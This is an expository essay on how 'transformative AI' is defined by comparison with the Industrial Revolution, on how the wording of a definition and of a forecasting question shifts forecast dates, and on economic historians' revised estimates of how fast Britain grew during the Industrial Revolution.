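# Transformative AI defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, and how the definition changes the forecast date

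## What a timeline question has to specify

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters express it as a probability distribution, with some chance on each coming year and usually some chance that the milestone never arrives. Such forecasts can influence funding priorities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that his view of the timeline was an important reason why Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for, planned to rank the risks of AI so high among its causes.

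The milestone in that essay was "transformative AI", which Karnofsky defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many forecasters have since adopted the term. Others forecast when a machine will pass a certain test or do every human job, and their dates differ partly because their milestones do. If one person gives 2035 for "advanced AI" and another gives 2060, a reader can't tell from the dates alone whether they disagree about the technology or mean different things by the term.

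### Event, threshold, moment, judge

A timeline question has to specify an event, a threshold for how much of it is enough, a moment that counts as its date, and someone or something that decides whether the threshold has been met. "When will the river flood the town?" is too vague because water stands in somebody's cellar most winters, and the question doesn't say whether that counts as a flood. A hydrologist who wanted to bet on it would pick an event (the river rises), a threshold (five metres), a moment (the first hourly reading above that mark) and a way to decide (the gauge by the bridge).

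Forecasters call the written rules for settling a question its resolution criteria. According to the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a website whose members forecast public events, these criteria spell out how and when a question will resolve. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing language models as forecasters, gives each model the exact event, the measurement source and the resolution date. It does not list a threshold separately, and many questions, such as whether a rocket will launch, do not need one. But AI enters office work gradually, so a question about it needs a stated threshold. Without one, the question could resolve as true when machines do 10% of the tasks or when they do 90%, and those points may be decades apart.

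Even when everybody agrees on the event, a timeline question has to specify the moment at which it counts as having happened. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that builds AI forecasting tools, gives the example of whether Waymo, the driverless-taxi firm, will "expand to London". A press release, a testing permit and a first paying passenger could each count as expanding, and they are months apart. Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, dated artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, to the moment when somebody develops a system capable of passing an "adversarial" Turing test. In that test, judges try in earnest to unmask the machine, and the rival human is among the top 5% of people and can consult experts. Under this definition, AGI arrives once such a system exists,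 which may be well before anyone runs the test.

When people write a timeline question, the detail they most easily forget to specify is who will judge whether the event has happened. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. Gil (2021) reports in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that, even with a set price and deadline, it was unclear as the deadline approached what "restaurant", "regularly" or even "sell" meant. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its cultured meat away. The two sides needed an arbiter, who made a ruling but was still not certain it was right.

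Naming a judge in advance helps only if the judge will give an answer. Gil also describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The exchange relied on the US Department of Defense to confirm a launch. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details for national security reasons, and the exchange settled the contract as if no launch had happened.

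When no instrument or agency measures an outcome, a panel can judge it. Tetlock (2015) described this approach in *Edge Master Class 2015*. He is the psychologist who led the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and he credited the idea to Drazen Prelec, an MIT researcher who had worked with the team. In his example, forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will, at the end of 2016, consider Russia more aggressive than in 2015, and "more aggressive" means whatever the panel concludes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, uses a panel for AI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks,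 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then had forecasters predict whether most members of its expert panel would agree that such a system exists. This question specifies all four parts. Read literally, though, the date being forecast is when the panel agrees, which may be some time after the system first exists.

### The clairvoyance test

A question is fully specified if someone who knew every future fact could answer it without asking what it meant. This test comes from decision analysis, the study of how to structure choices under uncertainty, and Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) called it the clarity test. Howard's clairvoyant has access to all future newspapers and instrument readings. In later teaching he added that she has no judgment, which makes the test hard to pass. She can report every shell that one country will fire at another, but she can't say whether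 the firing amounts to a "war" unless the question contains a rule, because governments now rarely declare war and prefer to speak of police actions. Metaculus gives that example to its question writers, along with one about AI: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The difficulty there is defining an AI's goal and telling one kind of goal from another.

The question "When will AI transform the economy?" is too vague to answer, even with every national account and payroll record of the next two centuries. "The economy" could be that of the United States or of the world. "Transform" sets no threshold; it might mean that growth doubles, that half of all jobs disappear, or that people keep the same jobs and do them with different tools. Even if it meant faster growth, the question would still have to specify whether AI must have caused it. Growth figures don't identify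 causes, so dividing the credit between AI, cheaper energy and a larger workforce takes judgment.

A timeline question has to specify which event it asks about. This could be the year a laboratory first builds systems able to transform the economy, the year firms put them to use, or the year output rises. If the question is about output, it also has to specify which edition of the growth figures will settle it. Statistical offices revise these figures long after first publishing them, so a year that crossed the threshold in one edition may fall below it in the next.

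A clairvoyant could answer this version of the question with a year or "never": "In which calendar year will the World Bank's first published estimate of real growth in world GDP exceed 10%?" Forecasters call such a measurable stand-in for a vague concept an operationalization. The 10% threshold is arbitrary. A careful writer would add a second source in case the World Bank stops publishing, as Metaculus advises for any question that depends on a single source.

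The repaired question has a serious flaw, because it no longer mentions AI. Recovery from a global catastrophe might push growth above 10% without AI, and AI might radically change working life while the economy grows at only 6%. Gil calls a question misaligned when its literal wording departs from what the person asking wanted to know, and he treats this as a separate fault from ambiguity. The clairvoyance test detects only ambiguity, so a misaligned question can still pass it.

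Tetlock described the same difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that everyone can settle tend to concern small matters, such as the yield on Spanish bonds, whereas policymakers care about large ones, such as the stability of the Eurozone. He proposes asking a cluster of small questions whose answers each slightly shift the odds on the large one. Metaculus similarly suggests breaking "Will the US decline as a world power?" into questions about the country's GDP rank, the dollar's standing as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Margaret Levi, who was in Tetlock's audience, objected that a series of separate incidents need not amount to a more aggressive China. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would tip the debate one way or the other.

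Writing precise questions takes a lot of work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, observe that earlier attempts to automate it relied on recurring data such as weather and stock prices. No such data exists for an economic transformation. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes two remaining options, which are to leave the terms loose and accept that forecasters will be talking about slightly different things, or to spend a great deal of effort on precision. It doesn't strongly recommend either. Loose terms seem worse for long timelines, because forecasters may not discover that they misread a question until it resolves, which takes a month for an election next month but decades for a question about 2050.

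### Medians and their conditions

A forecaster who has settled on a question still has to report a whole distribution, but most reports reduce it to one year. This is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has happened. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the median from the modal year, the single year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive. The two can be years apart. Suppose someone puts 12% on 2030, 10% on 2031, and then 8%, 7%, 6%, 5% and 4% on the years that follow, with the remaining 48% spread over later years and "never". The modal year is 2030, but the median is 2036, and a newspaper could report either as the year in which this person "expects" AI.

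AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against publishing only the year by which the chance reaches 50%. It suggests giving two points on the distribution, such as the years for 20% and 80%, so that readers can see how spread out the forecast is.

A further ambiguity can hide inside the word "median" itself. Take a forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the milestone happens at all, and who adds that, if it does happen, it is as likely to come by 2050 as later. Her conditional median is 2050. It is tempting to report that she sees a 50% chance of the milestone by 2050, and that is wrong. The chance that something happens by a given year is the chance that it ever happens, multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year given that it happens:

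P(by 2050) = P(ever) × P(by 2050, given that it happens) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So she gives 40% to 2050. Her unconditional median is the year in which the product reaches 0.5, which requires the second factor to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. If she puts that factor at 75% for 2065, a straight line between her two points reaches 62.5% around 2057. One forecaster with one set of beliefs can thus have two medians more than seven years apart. The figures could pass for a textbook invention, but they match what the Forecasting Research Institute reported for the median expert on its panel, with arrival before 2100 in place of arrival ever. (With a panel the multiplication is only approximate, since the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.)

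The difference grows as the chance of "never" grows. Someone who thinks the milestone has a 40% chance of ever happening has no unconditional median, because his cumulative probability never reaches 50%. He may still have a conditional median of 2035 if he believes the present approach will either succeed soon or fail for good. That date makes him look bolder than the previous forecaster, whose date was 2050, even though he thinks the milestone is only half as likely to happen.

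Other conditions are harder to undo. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes any slowdown that governments or companies might choose. A forecast "given that it ever happens" needs no second timeline, because the milestone never arrives if the condition fails. If progress is slower than is feasible, however, the milestone may well still arrive, only later. Making that forecast unconditional requires the probability of a slowdown and a second timeline in case one occurs.

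### Abilities and effects

The milestones are defined either by a machine's capabilities or by its effects on the world. AGI roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that causes a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for AI safety researchers, draws the same distinction.

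AGI and superintelligence are defined relative to the human mind, so it is natural to define them by abilities. Testing a machine could settle whether it qualifies as either, but only if the test had already been specified, and there are many different tests. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* reports that Misha Yagudin knew of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI", and *Best practices for question writing* gives "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings to use undefined.

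Karnofsky instead wanted to know how much AI might matter to people's lives, and for that purpose it was irrelevant whether a machine resembled a person. He also thought that a narrow system might matter enormously. One that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while lacking many human abilities, and a forecaster who waited for AGI would miss it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises a similar concern that the older terms imply we should worry mostly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

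AGI could also arrive without transformative AI, for example if a laboratory built a machine with every human intellectual ability and immediately locked it away. To settle a question about effects, someone has to judge, quite possibly years later, how much the world outside the laboratory has changed and whether AI caused the change.

The word "transformative" doesn't specify how large a change has to be, so the threshold has to come from the comparison with history. Open Philanthropy published a separate note to explain that it uses the word for something extremely large, and that others quite legitimately use it for less, as in "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

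## The definition by comparison with the Industrial Revolution

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution began as a way of choosing where to give money. For each cause that Open Philanthropy considered, Karnofsky asked how many people it affected, how deeply it affected them, and what its largest imaginable effect would be, however unlikely. In US policy, his extreme cases were reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he asked whether it could compare with the most significant developments in history, which he thought most causes could not. He had in mind the agricultural and industrial revolutions, each of which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

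He also used the precedents to answer the objection that such a change is too strange to take seriously. Two such changes had happened in roughly 10,000 years, the later one within the past 300, and he thought people had largely caused them by inventing things and spreading the results. If people caused two such changes by applying their intelligence, it is at least not absurd that machine intelligence could cause another.

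### Two definitions from 2016

The rough definition requires a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves much to judgment, so he added a detailed definition with three conditions, any one of which is enough.

AI meets the condition about research if it can do, without human help, everything human scientists would have to do to develop another technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on the required scale. The AI doesn't have to work alone in practice, and Karnofsky thought scientists might well work alongside it to make faster progress. He required the ability to work unaided to distinguish such systems clearly from the AI of 2016.

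Another condition covers AI that can perform the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. If the condition referred to present-day jobs instead, it would become harder to meet as AI advanced, because employers stop paying people for a task once a machine does it cheaply. Well-paid work accounts for a larger share of wages than of jobs, so AI that mastered office work but not farm work might pass the wage threshold long before the jobs threshold.

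The remaining condition is met if surveillance, autonomous weapons or any other technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of the transition.

A good part of the original detailed definition of transformative AI is about abilities, although people usually describe the term as being about effects. Only the condition on weapons and surveillance is purely about effects. The research condition combines the two, since the AI has to be capable of the scientists' work and the resulting technology has to transform the world. The jobs condition is about abilities, since a testing company could check it with a large set of work samples and a price list before anything in the economy had changed.

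Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he admitted that neither strictly implies the other. If a company built AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 for the same cost as human workers, but every large government banned it, the AI would meet the jobs condition without causing a transition. If AI instead made every human scientist ten times as productive, so that fifty years of discoveries arrived in five, it could well cause a transition, in which case it would meet the rough definition. But it would meet none of the detailed definition's three conditions if no system could do all of a scientist's work, AI still couldn't do most jobs, and the inventions that changed the world were medicines and reactors with no AI in them.

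A forecaster therefore faces two questions under one name, and either could have the earlier date.

### Why effects and not human likeness

The detailed definition does not mention consciousness or emotions. Karnofsky wanted a term that was mostly less restrictive than superintelligence, AGI or high-level machine intelligence, for two reasons. First, a powerful but narrow system might have different benefits and risks from a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. Second, his forecast relied on there being many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which would not require replicating most of what a human brain does.

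Because the definition is so broad, even Karnofsky, who coined it, could describe a system's abilities and still not know whether it qualified. In one of his examples, AI might greatly reduce the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, and so make surveillance far more powerful. He said, reasonably, that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how it played out.

### The forecast of at least 10% by 2036

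In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He called that estimate moderately robust, but he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%.

Karnofsky's main evidence was many conversations with three friends who were AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing core open problems, meaning kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list didn't seem especially long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that most of these discussions were undocumented and he couldn't expect outsiders to find them convincing. To show that his 10% estimate was meaningful, he named events he thought less likely. For example, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat made from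 stem cells would compete with ordinary meat over the same twenty years.

He also drew on a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, although he had serious reservations about it and suspected that many respondents had answered without much thought. Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year by which the researchers saw a 10% chance of it was 2024, and the mean was 2034. AI Impacts later used the same phrase for a much harder milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers.

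These answers are about a different milestone, and they support the forecast only if transformative AI is the broader category. If every machine that can do most professions also counts as transformative, then transformative AI can't arrive later than such a machine, and

P(transformative AI by 2036) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by 2036)

Karnofsky claimed only that this was mostly true. It nearly holds under the jobs condition, although the survey set no limit on cost. But it can fail under the rough definition, because someone might build the machine and never release it.

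The inequality follows from the definitions alone, because adding another way to qualify can raise the probability but can't lower it. Karnofsky's 10% is for transformative AI as he broadly defined it, so anyone who quotes it as his forecast for human-level AI attributes a bolder claim to him than he made.

A second 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, which explained why AI deserved priority, gave the rough definition with the same forecast of at least 10% within twenty years and referred readers elsewhere for the detailed definition. The same number was therefore applied to two definitions, neither of which implies the other. Half of the twenty years have now passed. Because the forecast gives only a minimum probability, the outcome in 2036 won't by itself prove it wrong, whether or not transformative AI has arrived.

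### How large is "transformative"?

Luke Muehlhauser wrote Open Philanthropy's 2019 note on the term "transformative AI" because most people who came across the definition without already knowing the organisation's work misunderstood it. He partly blamed the phrase "fourth industrial revolution", associated with Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum.

That phrase implies three earlier industrial revolutions, which were not equally large. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions. A fourth industrial revolution could be a very big event and still fall far below his threshold. Open Philanthropy meant a change comparable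 to the first, but many readers thought it meant any industrial revolution. Muehlhauser left the agricultural revolution off the chart because most of it happened before recorded history, so the chart shows the size of only one of the two events in Karnofsky's definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, split the term to address the same confusion. They had found it used for changes like those that followed electricity or the internal combustion engine, for changes like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and for the effects AI was already having on society. The first two uses have different thresholds, and the third has hardly any.

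Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone first looked for what all transformative changes have in common, and settled on practical irreversibility, meaning that a change shifts some trajectory of human life in a way that people can't in practice undo. Their most modest example is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878. Many people now consider the layout poor, but too much depends on it for anyone to change it. Irreversibility can't be enough by itself, or every entrenched standard like the keyboard would be transformative. The two researchers also added breadth, or how many areas of life change, and extremity, or how large the change is for the time it takes. Their 2019 version included a further dimension, "fundamentality", for how deeply a change reaches into the way people live and work. They dropped it when they revised the paper as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

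The revised version sorts AI into three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical comparison is with nuclear weapons.
- Transformative AI could cause practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life and society. The comparison is with electricity and the internal combustion engine, and a rise in productivity throughout the economy would be a key sign of it.
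- Radically transformative AI meets the same standard of breadth, and its effects could also be extreme enough to change the measures of human progress radically or to reverse trends that had seemed irreversible. Only here does the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions come in.

Electricity is the standard example of what economists call a general purpose technology, one that improves for a long time, has many uses and spreads across the economy. It is also the model for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, which they simply call "transformative AI". Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their radical level. A forecaster using his definition and another using theirs can both write "transformative AI by 2040" and be predicting events of very different size. Radically transformative AI also meets the middle standard, so the middle level can't come later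 than the radical level and will probably come earlier. Someone who mistakes a date for an electricity-sized change for the date of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution will expect the larger change too soon.

There is a good practical argument for a middle level. Many researchers think the radical level is centuries away or impossible, but they may still be willing to discuss an AI that matters as much as electricity did. The harm from such an AI could also be severe, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it received too little attention.

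One weakness of the scheme as a basis for forecasts, though, is that its levels refer to *potential* change without specifying how probable that change must be. They refer to potential because nobody can say in advance what a type of system will do to society, and an observer can confirm that a change is irreversible only by waiting, perhaps for decades, to see whether anyone reverses it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that existing AI could plausibly reach the narrow level if police forces and governments used it widely enough for surveillance. If that possibility is enough to meet the definition, narrowly transformative AI already existed when they wrote.

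They also noticed that the historical comparison is awkward because it compares a technology with a period. AI is more naturally compared with nuclear weapons and electricity, which are also technologies. During the Industrial Revolution, many technologies and social changes acted on each other, and historians do not agree that steam power alone explains it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone replied that AI may be less like a single technology than a method that generates a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning. Karnofsky's wording also reduces the problem, because AI that *precipitates* a transition may set it off without being responsible for everything in it.

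### Other wordings

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda written at Oxford, defined transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". He chose a meaning between two others that he described in a footnote. At the high end, "transformative" refers to revolutionary impacts, which he illustrated with Karnofsky's sentence. At the low end, it refers to the mundane reorganisation of an industry.

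His reasons were partly strategic. Most discussion of AI's effects was not about revolutions, and a broader term would let his field take part in it, though researchers might then lose sight of the most important cases. He also argued from history that most people who saw the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines would not have thought them revolutionary, so a researcher who looks only for revolutions may miss the start of one.

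Dafoe set his lower limit in the introduction, where he wrote that AI might transform welfare, wealth or power as much as the nuclear revolution "or even" the industrial one. He reported that experts saw a chance of roughly 10% of AI on that scale within a decade and 25% within two. According to a footnote, these figures came from a survey about AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. Like Karnofsky, Dafoe used a forecast for a demanding milestone as evidence about an easier one. This is legitimate if one treats the figures as minimums, but readers who skip the footnote will mistake them for a forecast of transformative AI, which none of the surveyed experts made. Four years later, Dafoe (2022) wrote that AI might transform welfare, wealth and power to an extent "greater than" the nuclear or industrial revolution, which raises the comparison to Karnofsky's scale or beyond.

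Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on American public opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, had already used a wording close to Karnofsky's. It defines transformative AI as advanced systems "whose long-term impacts may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This definition omits the agricultural revolution, and "long-term" doesn't specify how many decades to wait before judging the impacts. Within about a year, Dafoe had used an intermediate threshold in one document and a revolutionary one in another.

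In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) defined transformative AI by its capabilities, without reference to its effects. He placed AI systems on a line from narrow programs, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, to superintelligence. Citing slides by Dafoe, he put transformative AI in the middle, perhaps nearer to the general end, because it can go beyond a single narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. A superintelligence that remade the world would be too capable to meet this definition. A modest assistant that writes letters and summarizes meetings would meet it because it has more than one skill, so by this wording transformative AI arrived some years ago.

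Horowitz compared the overall impact of AI with that of electricity and the internal combustion engine, as did CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank on security policy. CNAS then immediately recommended thinking about AI in the context of "the industrial revolutions of the past", in the plural. From that passage, a reader could take either of the two thresholds that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguished.

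The wording of these definitions also affects the forecast date. Karnofsky's rough definition requires AI that "precipitates" a transition, so the transition has to happen. Dafoe's requires only that AI "could lead to" radical changes, so a system may qualify as soon as it is built, or arguably while it is still a plausible design. The research group Epoch defined transformative AI as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial revolution", as quoted in a survey of definitions by Convergence Analysis, an organisation that studies AI scenarios. A system never deployed outside a laboratory might meet Epoch's and Dafoe's definitions but not Karnofsky's. The later discussion of invention and adoption covers how many years apart the resulting dates could be.

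### Three test cases

The table shows which hypothetical AIs would count as transformative under each wording. One has exactly the same effects as nuclear weapons, and another has exactly the same effects as electricity. The AI in the last column designs one decisive technology and can do nothing else.

| Definition | Effects like those of nuclear weapons | Effects like those of electricity | Designs one decisive technology |
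|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | No | No | Yes, if a transition follows |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | No, only narrowly transformative | Yes | Yes, and perhaps radically so |
| Dafoe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the long-term effect is large enough |
| Horowitz | Effects are irrelevant | Effects are irrelevant | No, too narrow |

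Nuclear weapons changed the calculations of great powers suddenly and, as far as anyone can tell, permanently. That is a radical change in power, which is enough to meet Dafoe's definition. It is not enough for Karnofsky's detailed definition, which mentions autonomous weapons only as drivers of a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. On Muehlhauser's measures, no other event in recorded history comes close to that scale. A large nuclear war would reverse this second judgment, even after eighty years, because hardly anyone would then deny that nuclear weapons had transformed civilisation.

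Careful people may classify the same history differently. In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone listed nuclear power alongside electricity as a general purpose technology. In the revised paper they wrote that its effects had stayed within a few domains, such as infrastructure and the military. No new fact about the twentieth century seems to have prompted the change. If two researchers can reclassify a technology after decades of evidence, the members of a panel that has to classify AI while the evidence is still coming in will probably disagree too.

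The definitions differ most clearly on electricity. It changed nearly every part of daily life, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that it did not change the nature of civilisation as agriculture did, or move the measures of well-being as far as the Industrial Revolution did. The "no" in Karnofsky's row depends on when one says the Industrial Revolution ended. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the economist Robert Ayres, who counts five technological transformations since 1770. The first two, built on coal and steam, make up the first industrial revolution, and electricity belongs to the next, from 1860 to 1900. If the whole period from 1770 to 1900 counts as a single Industrial Revolution, electricity is part of the standard for comparison, and it makes little sense to say that it falls short of that standard.

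Karnofsky's definition seems made for the last case, a hypothetical program that works out how to build an extremely cheap, clean and scalable source of energy. He listed such an energy source as one of the developments that are potentially transformative in their own right. The program does all the scientists' work on that problem but can't do unrelated tasks, such as answering an email. It is far from AGI, and Horowitz's wording excludes it. It qualifies under the research condition as long as the energy source drives a transition and people credit it with doing so.

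Under that proviso, testing the software alone can't establish whether it is transformative AI. Suppose two worlds have identical copies of the program, but a treaty forbids the new power stations in one, while countries in the other build them everywhere and the economy changes beyond recognition. Only the copy in the second world is transformative AI. Even there, nobody could apply the label on the day the program finished its work. Dafoe points out that after Fleming discovered penicillin, about ten years passed before there was convincing proof that it worked and a major funder thought it worth serious investment.

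Karnofsky evidently wanted to count the program as transformative AI, although one could object that the cheap energy deserves all the credit for transforming the world. His rough definition requires AI to precipitate the transition, and under his research condition AI may do so through another technology. But that condition covers only systems able to do *all* the necessary work unaided. If the program did 95% of the design and three engineers did the rest, it would fail the research condition and might still satisfy the rough definition. A judge would have to decide, a decade or more later, how large the engineers' share was.

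### The term after 2020

Later writers have tended to loosen the comparison with history. Convergence Analysis quotes Karnofsky's 2021 description of AI powerful enough to bring us into "a new, qualitatively different future", which mentions neither the agricultural nor the Industrial Revolution. Its own definition is AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Like Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, this requires broad and irreversible change, but not the extreme change that distinguishes their radical level. Yet Convergence Analysis says it uses the two revolutions as loose benchmarks. Read strictly, its definition would include AI with an impact comparable to electricity's, which the benchmarks would exclude.

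*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, lists "transformative AI" with "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" among the older terms for advanced AI, to which the success of large language models has added many new ones. The review describes a field that lacks clarity about many of its key terms, and the history of "transformative AI" fits that description.

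Economists have also adopted the term. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, November 2024), covers questions about growth, innovation, the distribution of income, decision-making power, geopolitics, the flow of information, AI safety and human well-being. The term doesn't need a sharp threshold when it names a research field, because an economist can study how wages change as AI becomes more capable without deciding at what point it becomes transformative. A forecaster has to choose that point in order to give a date.

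The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry, last edited in September 2023, still gave Karnofsky's original wording in March 2026. Muehlhauser's clarification was still online in July 2026, with an editor's note warning that Open Philanthropy has changed its name and that some of the content may be outdated. But not all newer forecasting questions use the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question about AGI sets its threshold by comparison with human professionals.

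## How large, how fast and how datable the Industrial Revolution was

Karnofsky's definition takes its threshold from the Industrial Revolution, so a forecaster who uses it needs to know how large that change was. Economic historians now think the British economy grew only a little over half as fast in the early nineteenth century as their predecessors believed, and some date the start of productivity growth to about 1600.

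### How fast Britain grew

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole tried to measure the growth of the whole British economy, where earlier writers had mostly described particular industries. They estimated that output per head began to rise much faster after 1785. According to Wrigley's *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), in 1985 Nicholas Crafts reviewed twenty years of later work and concluded that this spurt was an illusion.

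Part of the trouble lay in how the early estimates were calculated. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, blames the price index that Deane and Cole used to convert money incomes into quantities of goods. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, find a different fault in Walther Hoffmann's older index of industrial production. Hoffmann had series for only 56% of industry and scaled all of them up to represent the whole. This in effect counted cotton and iron twice, and both grew much faster than the rest of industry. Crafts and Knick Harley corrected this by scaling up only the other industries. Broadberry and colleagues then rebuilt the national figures year by year from the output of farms, industries and services.

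The table shows annual percentage growth in total British output. Its top row comes from accounts that Charles Feinstein published in 1981, which relied on Deane and Cole.

| Estimate | 1760–1780 | 1780–1801 | 1801–1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, from Deane and Cole | 1.1 (for 1761–1800) | 1.1 (for 1761–1800) | 2.7 |
| Crafts and Harley | 0.64 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Broadberry and colleagues | 0.83 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

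These rates are unremarkable by modern standards. Britain grew by about 2% a year between 1973 and 1995, faster than the newest estimates of 1.6% for 1801–1830.

Much of the growth also came from a rising population. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that output per head grew by 0.20% a year in 1760–1780, 0.57% in 1780–1801 and 0.16% in 1801–1830, and that its growth exceeded 1% only after 1830. These rates compound to a rise of about 23% in seventy years. For nearly the same period, Wrigley calculates a rise of 87% from Deane and Cole's figures and 29% from Crafts's. Since the estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century have hardly changed, the slower growth means that Britain started out richer, with an economy in 1760 about 60% larger than Deane and Cole supposed.

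Even the low rates are uncertain. The rate for 1801–1830 is 0.16% when calculated from single years but 0.41% when calculated from ten-year averages. A forecaster asking whether AI had doubled the growth rate of the Industrial Revolution would get a different answer depending on which figure served as the baseline.

Economists also ask how much of the growth came from doing things better, as opposed to using more workers and machines. They call that part total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, and they calculate it as a remainder:

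growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Here α is the share of profits in national income. For 1800–1830, Crafts uses a share of 0.4, with capital growing by 1.59% a year and hours worked by 1.33%. Together these account for 1.43 percentage points of the 1.62% annual growth in output, which leaves productivity growth of 0.19% a year. In Feinstein's earlier accounts it was 1.3%. On the revised figures, productivity growth did not reach that rate until 1856–1873, and it rose to 2.44% in 1950–1973. Crafts warns that estimates of hours worked are not very reliable, and one alternative series would imply that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800.

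The new machines were still important. Between 1801 and 1830, industrial output grew by nearly 2.7% a year, while agricultural output grew by 0.5%. But the famous inventions transformed a few industries that were too small to raise the national average much.

### When it began, and whether it was a revolution

If Britain was already rich in 1760, it must have grown earlier. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, looked for the start with two series that reach back to 1250, real wages and population. When the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker has less of it to work with, so wages fall as the population grows. In its simplest form their model is

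w = constant + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l that of the number of workers and a that of productivity. In this equation α measures how steeply wages fall as the population grows. The Black Death allows an estimate of α, because it reduced the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. From 1300 to 1450 England's population halved and wages rose. By 1630 both had returned almost exactly to where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, population and wages began to rise together, so a must have been rising too.

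Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 0.2% a year from 1600 to 1800 and about 0.5% a year from 1810 to 1860. Productivity grew faster after 1800, but they attribute much of the faster growth in output to land mattering less to production once steam power spread. Their method assumes that medieval employers paid workers what their labour added to output, which they admit is a strong assumption. The dispute is also unresolved. Gregory Clark's rival series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas the Bouscasse series nearly doubles between 1500 and 1850.

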